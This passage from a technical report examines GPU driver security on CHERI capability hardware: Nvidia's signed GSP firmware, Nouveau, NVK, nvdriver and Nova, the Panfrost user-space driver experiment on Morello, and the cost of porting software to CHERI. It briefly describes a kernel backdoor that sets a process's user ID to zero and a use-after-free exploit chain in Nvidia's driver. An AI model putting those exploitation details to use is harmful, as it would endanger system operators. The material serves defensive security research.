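| Pascal, Volta | Yes | No | No |
| Turing and later, with GSP firmware | Yes | Yes, through the firmware | Yes, through the firmware |

The GSP firmware that Nvidia uses in its own driver restored these functions. Skeggs (2023), then at Red Hat, wrote the code that boots it from Nouveau, in *drm/nouveau/gsp/r535*. Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* reported that the support covered Turing and newer GPUs. Ada cards use the firmware by default, but owners of Turing and Ampere cards have to turn it on with a module option. Nouveau's status page now marks nearly all power management as done for Turing and later, apart from reading the thermal sensors. Pascal and Volta cards did not benefit because they have no GSP.

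Nouveau regained higher clock speeds by relying on more of Nvidia's closed code. This is a drawback for an operator who wants to recompile as much as possible, but without that code, recent GPUs barely work.

### How the chip recognises Nvidia's firmware

Nvidia signs its firmware with RSA, which uses a pair of keys. The public key is two numbers, *n* and *e*, where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. The private key is a third number, *d*, which is easy to calculate from the primes but impractical to find without them. To sign a file, Nvidia reduces it to a short number called a hash, which changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. If the hash, padded to a standard length, is *m*, the signature is *s* = *m*ᵈ mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *m*ᵈ by *n*. The chip checks that *s*ᵉ mod *n* equals *m*.

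As an example with small numbers, let *n* = 33 (3 × 11), *e* = 3 and *d* = 7. If the firmware's hash is 4, Nvidia's signature is 4⁷ mod 33 = 16. The chip calculates 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the hash, and runs the file. If somebody rebuilds the firmware and the hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the chip rejects the file. A valid signature for 5 would be 14, but calculating it requires *d*. Anyone can factor 33 and find *d*, but Nvidia's real *n* is 3,072 bits long, and no published method can factor a number of that size in practice.

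On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the check goes through a separate security processor, as *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes:

1. When the GPU gets power, the security processor starts from code in read-only memory, before the host has loaded any driver.
2. The driver sends it a message with the location of a small loader program in main memory, along with the loader's hash, signature and public key.
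3. The security processor verifies the signature and starts the loader.
4. The loader authenticates the main GSP firmware and launches it.

The driver supplies the public key, so an outsider could send a different key with a matching signature. The chip therefore also has to check that the key is Nvidia's. Chips usually do this by comparing the key with a fingerprint the manufacturer has permanently stored in the hardware.

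Ampere GPUs reach the same result in more steps. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, read-only code on one control processor verifies a program called Booter, which then verifies the GSP firmware and starts it on a second control processor.

Publishing the firmware's source code would not change this. An outsider could fix a flaw in it or compile it with extra checks, but the result would have a new hash and no valid signature. Reverse engineering can reveal what the firmware does, but not Nvidia's private key. An outsider cannot easily boot the genuine firmware and alter it afterwards either. Courbot explains that on the Maxwell cards, a signed loader first sets aside a write-protected region of GPU memory so that nobody can tamper with the other firmware there. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes a protected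 region on Ampere that only the most trusted signed code can access.

If Nvidia published its firmware source and outsiders could reproduce the binary exactly, they could confirm that the signed file came from the source they had inspected. To run modified firmware, they would still need Nvidia to sign their builds or let owners register their own keys, as many PCs do for boot loaders.

### When the firmware's messages change

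An independent driver boots Nvidia's firmware and then sends it requests through the same kind of message queue that Nvidia's module uses. Its developers no longer have to work out most of the hardware's behavior. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, most of what Nouveau had to reverse engineer is now inside the firmware. Developers can also read the message layouts in Nvidia's published kernel modules.

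But Nvidia changes those layouts between releases, while Linux developers have to keep old kernels working indefinitely. Courbot pointed out this difficulty in 2016, before the GSP existed. Because of it, Nouveau stays with one firmware release until there is a reason to move.

In 2025, Nouveau's developers moved from firmware release 535 to release 570 because they were adding support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Skeggs (2025), by then at Nvidia, described the work in *[PATCH 00/60] add support for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*. Of the 60 patches, 24 dealt with calls that differed between the two firmware releases, and 16 added the new GPUs. The patches put an intermediate layer around each call that had changed. When Nouveau needs a new command queue, for example, its general code makes the same request with either release, and the layer packs the parameters in the format of the firmware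 that is running.

The number of patches is a crude measure of effort, but it suggests that tracking the firmware can take as much work as supporting new chips. Nouveau's developers can at least choose when to do that work. They have to match only the firmware, while anyone who maintains a fork of Nvidia's modules has to match libcuda as well.

### NVK in 2026

NVK is a driver for Vulkan, an open standard for graphics and general computing on GPUs. It is part of Mesa, the collection of open-source graphics drivers that most Linux distributions use. *Mesa 25.2 brings new hardware support for Nouveau users* (Ekstrand, 2025) lists support for GPUs from Kepler through Blackwell. It describes Hopper as mostly enabled but untested, because most NVK developers have no access to a Hopper GPU. Almost all Hopper GPUs went into data centers, so NVK is untested on the machines that matter most for large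 models.

Nvidia publishes some hardware documentation in a repository called open-gpu-doc. Mesa's *NVK* page calls it "what little documentation we have". Most of it is class headers, which list the commands that each engine of the GPU accepts and the fields inside them. A header shows which field holds the address of the program to run, but not necessarily which other commands must come first. According to the page, support for a new GPU generation may take up to a year after launch, while developers wait for hardware and documentation.

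NVK has become much more useful for AI. Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and Nvidia's GPUs have special units for it. A Vulkan feature called cooperative matrices lets programs use those units. In *Cooperative Matrix in NVK*, Herbst (2025) reported that NVK initially ran a small benchmark at 20% of the speed of Nvidia's driver. By September 2025, it had reached up to 70% in the main version and up to 92% in a development branch. In *ramalama/mesa*, Linux graphics developer Dave Airlie (airlied, 2025) described testing language models on NVK with llama.cpp, an open program for running them.

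Mesa (2026) version 26.2, released in August 2026, added more arithmetic features to NVK and an extension that lets the driver load GPU programs Nvidia has already compiled. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's open-source NVK Vulkan driver gets experimental DLSS support in Mesa 26.2* explains that the extension is meant to run DLSS, Nvidia's image upscaler for games. The extension loads only the part of a CUDA binary that runs on the GPU, so programs that call libcuda or cuBLAS on the host still lack those libraries.

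### What a capability port would gain

NVK and Nouveau would avoid the worst problem with Nvidia's own stack, that it runs a closed library in the same process as the model. A porter could compile the application, NVK and the kernel driver as pure-capability code. Nouveau's requests, like those of most modern Linux graphics drivers, carry addresses as 64-bit integers, so their layouts would stay the same on CHERI. Because the porter can change both NVK and the kernel driver, those fields could instead carry capabilities, with bounds from the allocator that created the buffer. The kernel would then not have to trust whatever length an old binary sent.

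Nobody appears to have published a CHERI build of either driver. Such a build would be most useful for running a model on one GPU, or a few, with software that supports Vulkan. It would not run the usual software for large AI servers, because PyTorch's Nvidia support, NCCL and nearly every fast serving program assume CUDA, which recompiling NVK would not provide. Developers could write a CUDA substitute on top of the open drivers, and the DGX Spark project described later reuses NVK's sequence for launching GPU programs, but writing a substitute would be far more work than porting the drivers.

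### Running CUDA on someone else's kernel module

The other way to get CUDA would be to run Nvidia's closed libraries on an independent kernel driver. In the 2024 forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, an Nvidia employee said this was not possible on Nouveau and might or might not become possible. libcuda issues Nvidia's own ioctls, and Nouveau implements a different set. The employee also said Nvidia had helped Nouveau and NVK with documents and patches, but that this help was too modest to count as support.

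That is still true of Nouveau, but in late 2026 a different independent module ran Nvidia's libraries. *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (Linuxiac, 2026) describes nvdriver, a replacement for `nvidia.ko` written mostly in Rust, which runs unmodified CUDA, PyTorch and NCCL. *NVDRIVER will Nvidias GPU-Sperren knacken und taktet die V100 höher* (SecurityDog, 2026) names the developer as Eric Hartford, who used AI to help reverse engineer Nvidia's release 580.178.04. Hartford reportedly started because Nvidia's open modules exclude the Tesla V100, a Volta data-center card.

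nvdriver works because it reproduces the ioctls that libcuda expects, and that also ties it to one release. In *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?*, InsiderLLM read the code and found that it needs the libraries from release 580.178.04 and firmware from the same package. The V100 was the only card with thorough tests on real hardware, mostly on a single eight-GPU server. For other families, the project had compared its Rust code with Nvidia's machine code in an emulator. One contributor got CUDA running on an RTX 3090, although direct reads between GPUs froze the machine. On the Ada and Turing cards that people had tried by 1 December, the GPU's firmware never started. Version 0.2, released that day, extended startup support to more generations, so these results may already be out of date.

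With the V100's memory at its normal speed, nvdriver performed about as well as Nvidia's driver. That is impressive for such a young project, because the V100 has no GSP, so the host has to do the work that firmware does on newer cards, and Nvidia has never published the source for that host code. AI has evidently made it much easier to reproduce a closed driver, and somebody may soon try the same with libcuda. Signed firmware is a different kind of barrier, and nvdriver loads Nvidia's firmware files just as other drivers do.

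For a CHERI port on Turing or later GPUs, nvdriver offers little beyond Nvidia's open modules. The libcuda above it is still a binary built with ordinary 64-bit pointers.

### Nova, and whether Rust makes CHERI unnecessary

Nova is meant to succeed Nouveau on GPUs with a GSP (Turing and later). Its lower part, nova-core, boots the firmware and exchanges messages with it. The upper part, nova-drm, will handle requests from applications. *Nvidia Driver Written in Rust Could Arrive With Linux Kernel 6.15*, published by It's FOSS, reported the first submission of nova-core in March 2025, and the kernel's documentation now covers how it boots Hopper and Blackwell chips.

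Applications could not yet use Nova in mid-2026. In June, Courbot (2026) wrote in *[PATCH v5 0/5] gpu: drm: nova: enable calling into nova-core* that nova-drm was "scheduled to expose a user-space API", and added a temporary way for nova-drm to call nova-core. Virtualization, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines, is further along. Maldonado (2026), in *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá*, reported that part of the support would enter Linux 7.5 and the rest no earlier than 7.6. The host needs only nova-core and a small virtualization driver, and each virtual machine runs the rest of the graphics driver. CUDA was on the agenda of the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Nova GPU Workshop*, which does not show that Nova supports it.

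Rust matters to the case for CHERI because its compiler rejects most of the memory errors that CHERI catches at run time. One might argue that the host kernel needs capabilities much less if the GPU driver is written in Rust.

One of the flaws that Quarkslab found in Nvidia's C module supports this argument. The driver's record of the current operation was on the kernel stack, and a table shared across the driver held a pointer to it. Quarkslab used another bug to kill an operation halfway through, so the driver never removed the pointer. When a program next opened the GPU's device file, the driver used memory that the kernel had already freed. The compiler would reject this design in safe Rust, because a long-lived table cannot hold an ordinary reference to a short-lived variable. Rust is the better defence against this flaw, since CHERI Linux does not yet revoke leftover capabilities.

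But a driver cannot be written entirely in safe Rust. It has to write to hardware registers and share memory with a device that may change that memory at any moment, and the compiler cannot check either. Programmers put such code in blocks marked `unsafe` and are responsible for its safety. Nova's developers try to keep these blocks few. In *[PATCH v10 01/10] gpu: nova-core: create falcon firmware DMA objects lazily*, Courbot replaced a design that needed eight unsafe statements with one that holds the firmware in ordinary memory and copies it to device-accessible memory at the last moment, with no noticeable loss of speed. CHERI's bounds checks would help a Rust driver most in the unsafe code that remains.

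Nova also shares its address space with the rest of the Linux kernel, which is overwhelmingly C. *Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026) describes building the driver alongside the Rust interfaces it needs for PCI devices, memory transfers and other services, and those interfaces mostly wrap existing C code. A flaw in a C network driver could overwrite Nova's data however carefully Nova was written, whereas in a pure-capability kernel the hardware would check the network driver's memory accesses too. Rust also doesn't confine a malicious driver, because its author can write unsafe code, so confinement requires a compartment or a separate process.

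The protections of Rust and CHERI don't extend to the firmware. The kernel documentation shows that the GPU's control processors can transfer data to and from the host's main memory. The chip has a unit that restricts those transfers, but a host that does not trust the GPU has to rely on its own IOMMU.

Rust would remove a good part of the need for CHERI within the GPU driver, but much less of it in the kernel as a whole. A server that needs CUDA cannot use Nova yet and has to run either Nvidia's C module or nvdriver, which still contains some C.

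Running Nova on a CHERI machine would take more than recompiling it, because Nova is written in Rust. Rust code commonly assumes that `usize`, the standard integer for sizes and addresses, is as wide as a pointer, which is not true in pure-capability code. Rust compilers that handle the difference have so far been largely experimental, so for now a C driver such as Nouveau would probably be easier to port.

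## The Mali GPU driver on Arm's Morello board

Panfrost, an open-source driver for Arm's Mali GPUs, is the only GPU driver known to run on a CHERI machine. CheriBSD's developers compiled it as pure-capability code to run the small GPU built into Morello. Metzger and colleagues then moved most of the driver out of the kernel, so that a bug or backdoor in it would no longer give an attacker control of the whole machine, and measured how much this slowed programs. Panfrost is much smaller than Nvidia's driver, but nobody else appears to have tested these ideas on a working GPU.

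### How Panfrost reached Morello

Arm used to publish the source code for its Mali kernel driver but supply the user-space driver only as binaries, much as Nvidia does with CUDA today. Those binaries ran on Linux but not on FreeBSD (Bukin 2021, *The Panfrost Driver*). Volunteers led by Alyssa Rosenzweig traced how the user-space driver interacted with the kernel driver and wrote an open-source replacement for the user-space driver, which is now part of Mesa. Arm later joined the effort and supplied documentation.

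Bukin, a software engineer at Cambridge, wrote the matching kernel driver for FreeBSD. Morello boards were not ready, so he developed it on a cheap board with an older Mali GPU. He began in November 2020 and had the GPU working in about six months, most of which he spent on drivers for the board's display hardware. The hardest part of Panfrost itself was supporting the GPU's memory management unit, which translates the addresses that GPU programs use. Its page tables closely resemble those of a 64-bit Arm processor, but one flag has the opposite meaning and some permission bits differ.

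Those six months produced an ordinary FreeBSD driver. The CHERI version arrived with the CheriBSD release of December 2022. *Project news*, from CTSRD, the Cambridge and SRI project behind CHERI, announced a memory-safe adaptation of Panfrost and of the Direct Rendering Manager (DRM), the shared GPU code that FreeBSD borrows from Linux. The driver worked with both hybrid and pure-capability kernels, and the release notes for CheriBSD (2026) still include instructions for a graphical desktop on Morello.

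CheriBSD's developers could do this because they had the source for Panfrost, DRM and Mesa, which make up everything that runs on the host. Panfrost's interface is also small. Bukin lists seven ioctls, for tasks such as submitting a job, creating a buffer and waiting for a result. Nvidia's open kernel modules have a far larger interface, and the library that calls it is closed-source.

### A GPU outside the capability system

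Morello's GPU shares main memory with the processor but does not support capabilities. According to the University of Cambridge, the hardware clears the validity tags on any memory that the GPU overwrites.

This stops the GPU from forging capabilities, but the GPU can still read any memory its page tables map and overwrite any ordinary data there. CAPcelerate, a £1.2 million British research project, set out to investigate how capabilities could protect against such accelerators.

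Part of the project put capability checks inside a GPU core. Capabilities are twice the size of ordinary pointers, and a GPU keeps registers for thousands of threads at once, so a simple design would have needed 103% more register storage. Naylor and colleagues cut the extra storage to 14% by storing bounds and permissions once for neighbouring threads, which usually share them. They expect that compiler changes could halve that figure. Their test programs needed no source changes and ran 1.6% slower on average, but only Nvidia could build a similar design into an Nvidia GPU.

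In *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2025), Cheng, Markettos and colleagues placed a checking device between memory and accelerators that nobody can redesign. The processor gives this device a capability for each buffer that a task may use, and the device checks every memory access against those capabilities. The device slowed their benchmarks by 1.4% on average. They left out GPUs, which manage memory in more complicated ways, and assumed that the accelerator's driver was trustworthy.

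The GPU driver experiment dropped both of those restrictions. It used an unmodified commercial GPU and treated the driver as potentially malicious. The team had a partial prototype on an ordinary Linux board by February 2022, received its first Morello board that May, and had a user-space driver running on it by February 2023.

### Why a recompiled driver is still dangerous

Metzger and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to run code with kernel privileges through the GPU driver, either by exploiting an honest programmer's mistake or by inserting hostile code before the driver reaches its users. An earlier poster by Metzger, Markettos and colleagues, *Better Security for GPU Drivers*, singled out closed-source kernel modules as attractive places to insert such code because outsiders cannot examine them.

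Recompiling the driver for CHERI would not stop hostile code such as the two-line backdoor described earlier. The tampered driver would check each ioctl for a combination of parameters that normal programs never send. When the attacker's program sent it, the backdoor would start from `curthread`, a global variable that points to the calling thread's record. It would follow pointers from there to the process and then to the process's credentials, and set the user ID to zero, the administrator's ID. Each of these pointers is a valid capability with correct bounds and write permission, so the processor would raise no exception.

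To stop this, the driver must have no route to the kernel's private records at all. Metzger and colleagues considered building compartments inside the kernel, but that would mean adding security checks to a great many internal functions that were never designed to face an attacker. It would also make the kernel larger and give attackers more to aim at. They chose to run the driver in user space, where it can reach the kernel only through system calls, which developers have spent decades hardening. They compare five arrangements:

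| Where the driver runs | Bounds checks within the driver | Protection against forged kernel pointers | Kernel's private functions and records out of reach | Calls without switching page tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel, ordinary code | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kernel, pure-capability code | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Separate process, ordinary code | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Separate process, pure-capability code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
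| CHERI compartment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Windows, macOS and Linux use the first arrangement, and CheriBSD's normal Panfrost driver uses the second. The team built the last two. A separate process provides most of the protection against a hostile driver, even without CHERI. CHERI adds memory safety within the driver, finer control over the GPU's registers, and communication with less overhead.

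### Moving the driver into its own process

The new driver process sets up the GPU, creates buffers, submits jobs and responds when they finish. Applications and Mesa run unmodified. A small library loads alongside Mesa, catches the ioctls meant for Panfrost, and forwards them to the driver process through a Unix domain socket, a standard channel between programs on one machine. The GPU's data does not pass through the socket, because the application still maps its GPU buffers directly.

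Running one program on the GPU now goes like this:

1. Mesa issues an ioctl to submit the job, and the small library sends it to the driver process.
2. The driver process asks DRM's scheduler, which remains in the kernel, to queue the job.
3. When the GPU is ready, the scheduler wakes a thread in the driver process.
4. That thread writes the job's details to the GPU's MMIO registers, and the GPU starts work.
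5. The GPU finishes and sends an interrupt. A short handler in the kernel acknowledges it and wakes the driver process to do the rest.

The handler in step 5 has to be quick, so it cannot wait for another process to start running. But it belongs to the driver, which should not be trusted inside the kernel. The team therefore wrote it in eBPF, a restricted language for small programs that run in a kernel. Their eBPF interpreter is much more limited than the one in Linux. A handler cannot call kernel functions or share memory with other programs, and the interpreter holds a capability that covers only the device's registers. The handler can only read and write those registers and return a number.

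Panfrost normally writes the GPU's page tables itself, but a hostile driver must not control them, so the team moved this code into a separate 822-line component that stays in the kernel. They suggest that the GPU's maker would write this component and the operating system's maker would vet it. Only two of its functions can create page-table entries. One responds to page faults from the GPU, and the other maps a whole buffer in advance. Both will map only memory that the kernel has already set aside for a GPU buffer.

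For Panfrost alone, the new design increases the amount of privileged code. The original kernel driver has 3,209 lines, while the new design has 4,511: 2,669 of general support code in the kernel, 1,020 in the eBPF interpreter and 822 in the page-table component. Running the driver in a CHERI compartment adds another 1,017. But every GPU driver on a machine could share all of this code except the page-table component, so although the design looks like a poor trade for Panfrost, it could be an excellent one for a driver with more than a million lines.

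### Dividing the GPU's registers

The driver process needs to write to some of the GPU's MMIO registers, but it must not change the ones that set the location of the GPU's page tables. Otherwise, the driver could point the GPU at page tables of its own and bypass the vetted component.

An ordinary processor controls access to registers one memory page at a time, and a page usually holds 4,096 bytes, enough for about a thousand 32-bit registers. If a safe register and a dangerous one share a page, a process gets access to both or neither. A capability, however, can cover a single register. On Morello, the page-table registers sit together at the top of the GPU's range, so the kernel gives the driver process one capability that covers most of the registers but excludes those. If a GPU's dangerous registers were scattered among the others, the kernel could give the driver a list of capabilities,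 one for each safe region.

*CAPIO* (Doku, Laughton and colleagues, 2025), from a separate team at Northwestern University, shows that the finer version works, using an ordinary Intel network card plugged into a Morello board. The kernel holds a list of the registers a program may use and how it may use them. The program gets a four-byte capability for each one, so it can read and write the control register, for example, but only read the status register. The register that controls interrupts is on the same page, 208 bytes after the control register, and the program gets no capability for it. When the team tried to reach it by adding 208 to the control register's pointer, the processor raised an exception. Because the program no longer had to call the kernel to send each packet, round trips for small network messages took up to 46% less time.

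Knowing which registers are safe is harder than enforcing the division. Arm had given documentation to Panfrost's developers, but the Cambridge team had none and worked from a header file that lists the registers' names but not their functions. They sorted the registers into broad groups, such as power management, performance counters and job control, and judged that only the page-table group was dangerous. A register with a harmless-sounding name might still have a side effect that nobody outside Arm knows about. Metzger and colleagues mention that early Nvidia GPUs had several indirect routes to their registers and video memory, left in for old operating systems, and that attackers have used an exposed debugging interface in Apple's GPUs. They would like chipmakers to publish an authoritative list of safe registers for each device.

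### Sharing an address space

In the simpler version of the design, the driver is an ordinary process with its own page tables. For each request, the processor has to switch from the application's page tables to the driver's and back, and the two processes have to copy their messages to each other.

The compartment version avoids both overheads. CheriBSD can start several processes in one address space, each with capabilities to only its own memory. An application can then send the driver a capability to a message instead of the message itself. In a test of 10,000 messages, sending capabilities took about 40 milliseconds regardless of message length, while copying took longer as the messages grew.

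Switching page tables also appears to make branch prediction less effective. Processors predict which way a program will branch so that they can start work early. Morello appears to discard the history behind these predictions whenever it changes address space, to stop one process from influencing another's predictions and so leaking its data. In a small test program that added vectors, this raised the number of processor cycles by 12%.

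A shared address space keeps that history but removes the protection. Metzger and colleagues therefore propose a new processor register that would limit guesses to the running process's code. They could not add it to a finished chip, so they imitated the slowdown it would likely cause by making the processor empty its pipeline at each switch. Their results for the compartment version are therefore estimates for a slightly improved Morello. On the actual board, an operator would have to accept the risk of such attacks or give up part of the gain in speed.

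Every program that shares the address space must also be pure-capability code, since ordinary code could make up an address in another program's memory and use it. This rules out precompiled Arm binaries. The team could not run some of the games in its graphics tests because too many of the libraries they needed had no pure-capability version, so it recorded the games' graphics commands on an Intel computer and replayed them on Morello. The same restriction would apply to Nvidia's existing libcuda, so a CUDA program could use only the version with a separate process.

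### What the move costs

The team compared both versions with CheriBSD's normal pure-capability Panfrost, using 14 computing benchmarks and 38 graphics tests. The figures show how much longer the programs took:

| | Separate process | CHERI compartment |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, mean | 7.9% | 6% |
| Computing, range | 0.1% to 48.2% | −0.2% to 36.6% |
| Graphics, mean | 5.5% | 5% |
| Graphics, range | −0.2% to 12.6% | 0.01% to 11.2% |

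These percentages leave out the overhead of CHERI itself, because the normal driver was also pure-capability code. Metzger and colleagues expect that overhead to be 2% to 3% on a production processor.

Someone who cannot recompile libcuda loses little, because the compartment version saves only about two percentage points on computing and half a point on graphics. Most of the benefit of moving the driver is available without the compartment version.

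A simple model explains why the results for individual programs vary so much. Let *s* be the number of jobs that a program submits to the GPU, *d* the time the normal driver takes to submit one, *u* the extra time when the driver is in user space, and *w* the time for everything else, which includes computing on the GPU and the processor and copying data. Then:

- time with the normal driver ≈ *s* × *d* + *w*
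- time with the user-space driver ≈ *s* × (*d* + *u*) + *w*

The move adds *s* × *u* to the running time, and its effect depends on how large that is compared with the rest. In an invented example, *d* is 20 microseconds and *u* is 50 microseconds. A program that submits 10,000 short jobs and spends 0.8 seconds on everything else takes 1 second with the normal driver and 1.5 seconds with the new one, which is 50% longer. A program that also takes 1 second with the normal driver but submits only 100 long jobs slows down by 5 milliseconds, or 0.5%.

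The measurements fit this pattern. The two benchmarks that submitted the most jobs for each millisecond of computing and copying also had the highest overheads. Gaussian, which solves systems of linear equations in many small steps, had an overhead of 48.2% in a separate process. Myocyte, which simulates heart muscle cells, was the only other benchmark above 20%, and the remaining twelve stayed below 9%. The number of system calls predicts the slowdown much less well. Hotspot3D had the largest increase in ioctls but hardly slowed down.

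Programs can also hide the extra time by submitting the next job while the GPU is still busy, as long as the processor does not need the previous job's result first. Only the first submission then causes a delay. The benchmarks with the highest overheads all waited for each job to finish.

The averages probably overstate the overhead for typical programs. The team measured how often 22 benchmarks submit jobs, then converted the 13 that submit most often and one from near the bottom of the list. It also changed some benchmarks to wait after every job, because slower submission had made them run faster by reducing the number of buffers in use at once. The team did not want this speedup to hide the driver's overhead.

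Much of *u* comes from the trip to DRM's scheduler in the kernel and back, which Morello's GPU needs because it has no scheduler in firmware. Metzger and colleagues point out that on a GPU with one, the user-space driver could submit jobs directly through MMIO registers. CUDA programs on Nvidia GPUs already launch most of their work this way, without calling the kernel module, so moving that module into a process would mainly slow down start-up, memory allocation and page faults on shared memory. A language model that writes text one token at a time launches many short GPU programs, as Gaussian does. Nobody has measured how much the move would slow it down, but on a server that loads the model once and runs it for days, the overhead could well be below the averages on Morello.

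### Limits of the prototype

Morello has a small mobile GPU. Arm's design slides (2019) list a single shader core, the unit that runs GPU programs, while Nvidia's GA100 data-center chip has 128 roughly comparable units. The team had to lower the resolution of some games to reach 30 frames per second. One of its graphics tests crashed the new driver until the team turned off an effect, and two other tests crashed the normal Panfrost driver.

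The team also switched off three of Morello's four processor cores to keep the comparison fair. The new driver uses several threads, so it would have gained more from the extra cores than the normal driver. On a server with dozens of cores, some of the driver's work could run alongside the application.

More seriously, the prototype had no protection against the use of freed memory, because the version of CheriBSD that lets processes share an address space did not include it. To add it, the system would have to cancel the driver's copy of a capability, as well as the application's, when the application frees the memory. In the long run, though, this protection may be a reason to move drivers out of the kernel. According to its website, CheriBSD now protects user-space programs against the use of freed memory but protects its kernel only against out-of-bounds access. A driver in user space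 could benefit from the stronger protection, which would matter for Nvidia's driver, given its recent use-after-free flaws.

The threat model also barely covers model weights. It concerns attackers who want control of the kernel, which the design makes much harder to get. But each application gives the driver process its open connection to the GPU, and the driver can have the kernel map GPU buffers into its own memory. A hostile driver could probably use this access to read whatever the application has put on the GPU, including weights. An operator could make it difficult to get the weights off the machine by using the operating system's existing sandboxes to deny the driver process any access to files or the network, which is not possible for a driver inside the kernel.

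### What Nvidia would have to supply

Metzger and colleagues expect their approach to work for other GPUs with larger drivers, because the open Linux drivers they could inspect all have the same main parts as Panfrost: page tables, interrupts, MMIO registers, and ioctls for buffers and jobs. Much of the extra code in big drivers consists of register definitions and support for more complicated hardware. The argument is reasonable for the general structure of a driver, and Nvidia's published modules do contain those parts. But those modules are about 360 times as long as Panfrost and differ from it in ways that affect the design.

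The first difference is that Nvidia's computing driver does not use DRM's scheduler or Mesa. The team built its kernel support code around DRM, so someone would have to write a new version for Nvidia's own ioctls. They would also need a pure-capability Linux kernel to run it on. Shaw (2025) reported in *CHERI Linux* that the chip designer Codasip had such a kernel compiling with nearly every option turned on, after changing 4,133 files. Compiling is a much easier test than running reliably with a large GPU driver.

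The GSP firmware is a bigger complication. On Morello, a driver that cannot reach the page-table registers cannot change which memory the GPU can access. On a recent Nvidia GPU, the driver can also send requests to the GSP, which does part of the memory management. A hostile driver process that could write arbitrary messages to the GSP's command queue might get the firmware to set up a mapping that the vetted component would have refused. That component would therefore have to check messages as well as registers, and be updated whenever the message format changes between releases. An IOMMU under the kernel's control would limit the GPU's access to main memory, but it would not protect the GPU's own memory, which holds the weights of a running model.

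Outsiders could start much of this work from Nvidia's published source, which includes the host's side of the page-table code. They could not easily work out which registers are safe, whether any of those registers gives indirect access to memory, and which firmware messages can change a mapping or make the GPU read from the host. Nvidia could document all of this without publishing the source of libcuda or the firmware. It would also have to compile libcuda as pure-capability code to let CUDA programs share an address space with the driver.

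Arm's experience suggests that a GPU maker can become more open over time. Newer Mali GPUs handle jobs differently, through a Command Stream Frontend (Brezillon 2023, *PanCSF*), and have a new open kernel driver named Panthor. In a 2025 talk, Arm said that two of its engineers help maintain Panthor, and that Panthor will support new GPUs before any other kernel driver does. Arm mostly licenses its GPU designs to other companies, which need drivers for many chips and systems. Nvidia sells complete GPUs along with the software that runs them, so it has less commercial reason to become more open.

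## What it costs to port software when the source is available

Panfrost is a small driver, so porting it gives little idea of how much work a larger driver would take. Researchers who have ported other software to CHERI usually report the share of source lines they had to change, which ranges from a few hundredths of a percent for desktop programs to as much as 10% for some memory allocators. For Nvidia's open kernel modules, that range would mean changing anywhere from a few hundred lines to more than a hundred thousand.

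### Six million lines of desktop software

In mid-2021, Watson, Laurie and Richardson compiled more than six million lines of C and C++ as pure-capability code (*Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem*, 2021). The software included the X11 display libraries, the Qt toolkit and much of the KDE desktop. They changed 1,584 lines for CHERI, or 0.026% of the total, and another 487 to make some dependencies optional. The work took about three staff-months.

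The amount of change needed for CHERI varied widely between libraries. Sixty KDE libraries, totalling 620,000 lines, needed no changes. Fontconfig, an older C library that finds fonts, needed 118 changes in 28,000 lines, or 0.42%. Newer C++ code tends to port easily because the language's standard containers do much of the pointer handling that C programmers write by hand.

The team also had unusual advantages. Watson leads the CHERI project at Cambridge, and Richardson wrote a doctoral thesis on C and C++ for CHERI. The team got the X11 client libraries working in about eight hours, but thought developers new to CHERI would have needed much longer to find the subtler errors. They had no Morello board yet, so they tested in an emulator, and they did not test exhaustively. When they finished, one theme for a simple desktop still crashed with a bounds violation.

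The port left out web browsers, LibreOffice and everything to do with the GPU, including Panfrost, and sent the picture over a network connection instead. Proprietary programs such as Zoom couldn't be adapted.

### Fifteen teams and a year on Morello

A port that changes few lines of code can still be difficult. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory lent Morello boards to 15 teams from industry and academia and funded them for up to 12 months. The teams chose their own software, including a smart camera, drone flight-control components, a web stack, a Python interpreter and an operating-system kernel. Six of the teams had used Morello before, but only one had extensive experience with CHERI.

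Faily (2025), in *Biting the CHERI bullet*, analysed the teams' final reports using grounded theory, a method in which a researcher labels passages of text and groups the labels into themes. Faily found six kinds of blocker:

| Blocker | What the teams ran into |
|---|---|
| Dependencies | Open-source packages with no CheriBSD version, and unstable development tools |
| Scarce knowledge | Outdated or contradictory documentation, with few realistic examples |
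| Missing utilities | No familiar development environments, and debuggers that could not match a crash in a compartment to its source line |
| Technical debt | Code that assumed a pointer size, or relied on Linux features that CheriBSD lacks |
| Performance | Slower machine-learning inference, and at times 35% less throughput in a popular communication framework |
| Platform instability | Boards that reset themselves, and drivers that crashed the kernel |

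Faily did not rank the blockers or count how many teams met each one, so the study does not show which took the most time. Faily did remark that documentation problems slowed almost every team, while only some had serious trouble with missing packages. Performance was adequate for an experimental board, but the teams could not tell how much of the slowdown came from CHERI and how much from Morello's particular design.

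One team could not install a Python package because it needed NumPy and SciPy, two standard numerical libraries that nobody had ported to the team's version of CheriBSD. Such gaps are still common, since CheriBSD offers more than 10,000 prebuilt memory-safe packages but more than 26,000 ordinary ones. Because NumPy and SciPy are open source, anyone with enough time can port them, which is not true of the closed-source libcuda.

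None of Faily's examples involves a closed binary that stopped a port. This is only weak evidence that closed binaries are harmless, because teams that choose their own software will naturally choose something they can recompile.

Faily also found three things that helped. CHERI's compilers and debuggers caught memory errors that other tools missed, the teams' code generally improved, and the source changes were small. To port one library of 216,650 lines, a team wrote ten lines to set up the build and changed 39 other lines. But finding the code to change sometimes took a long time, so Faily warns against measuring effort by line counts. Faily also expects low-level software to be harder to port.

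The compiler's default settings also give up some protection to keep old code working. Faily would prefer stricter defaults, and accepts that they would make porting more work. Some of the change rates in these studies may therefore be low because the porters chose weaker protection.

### C habits that break

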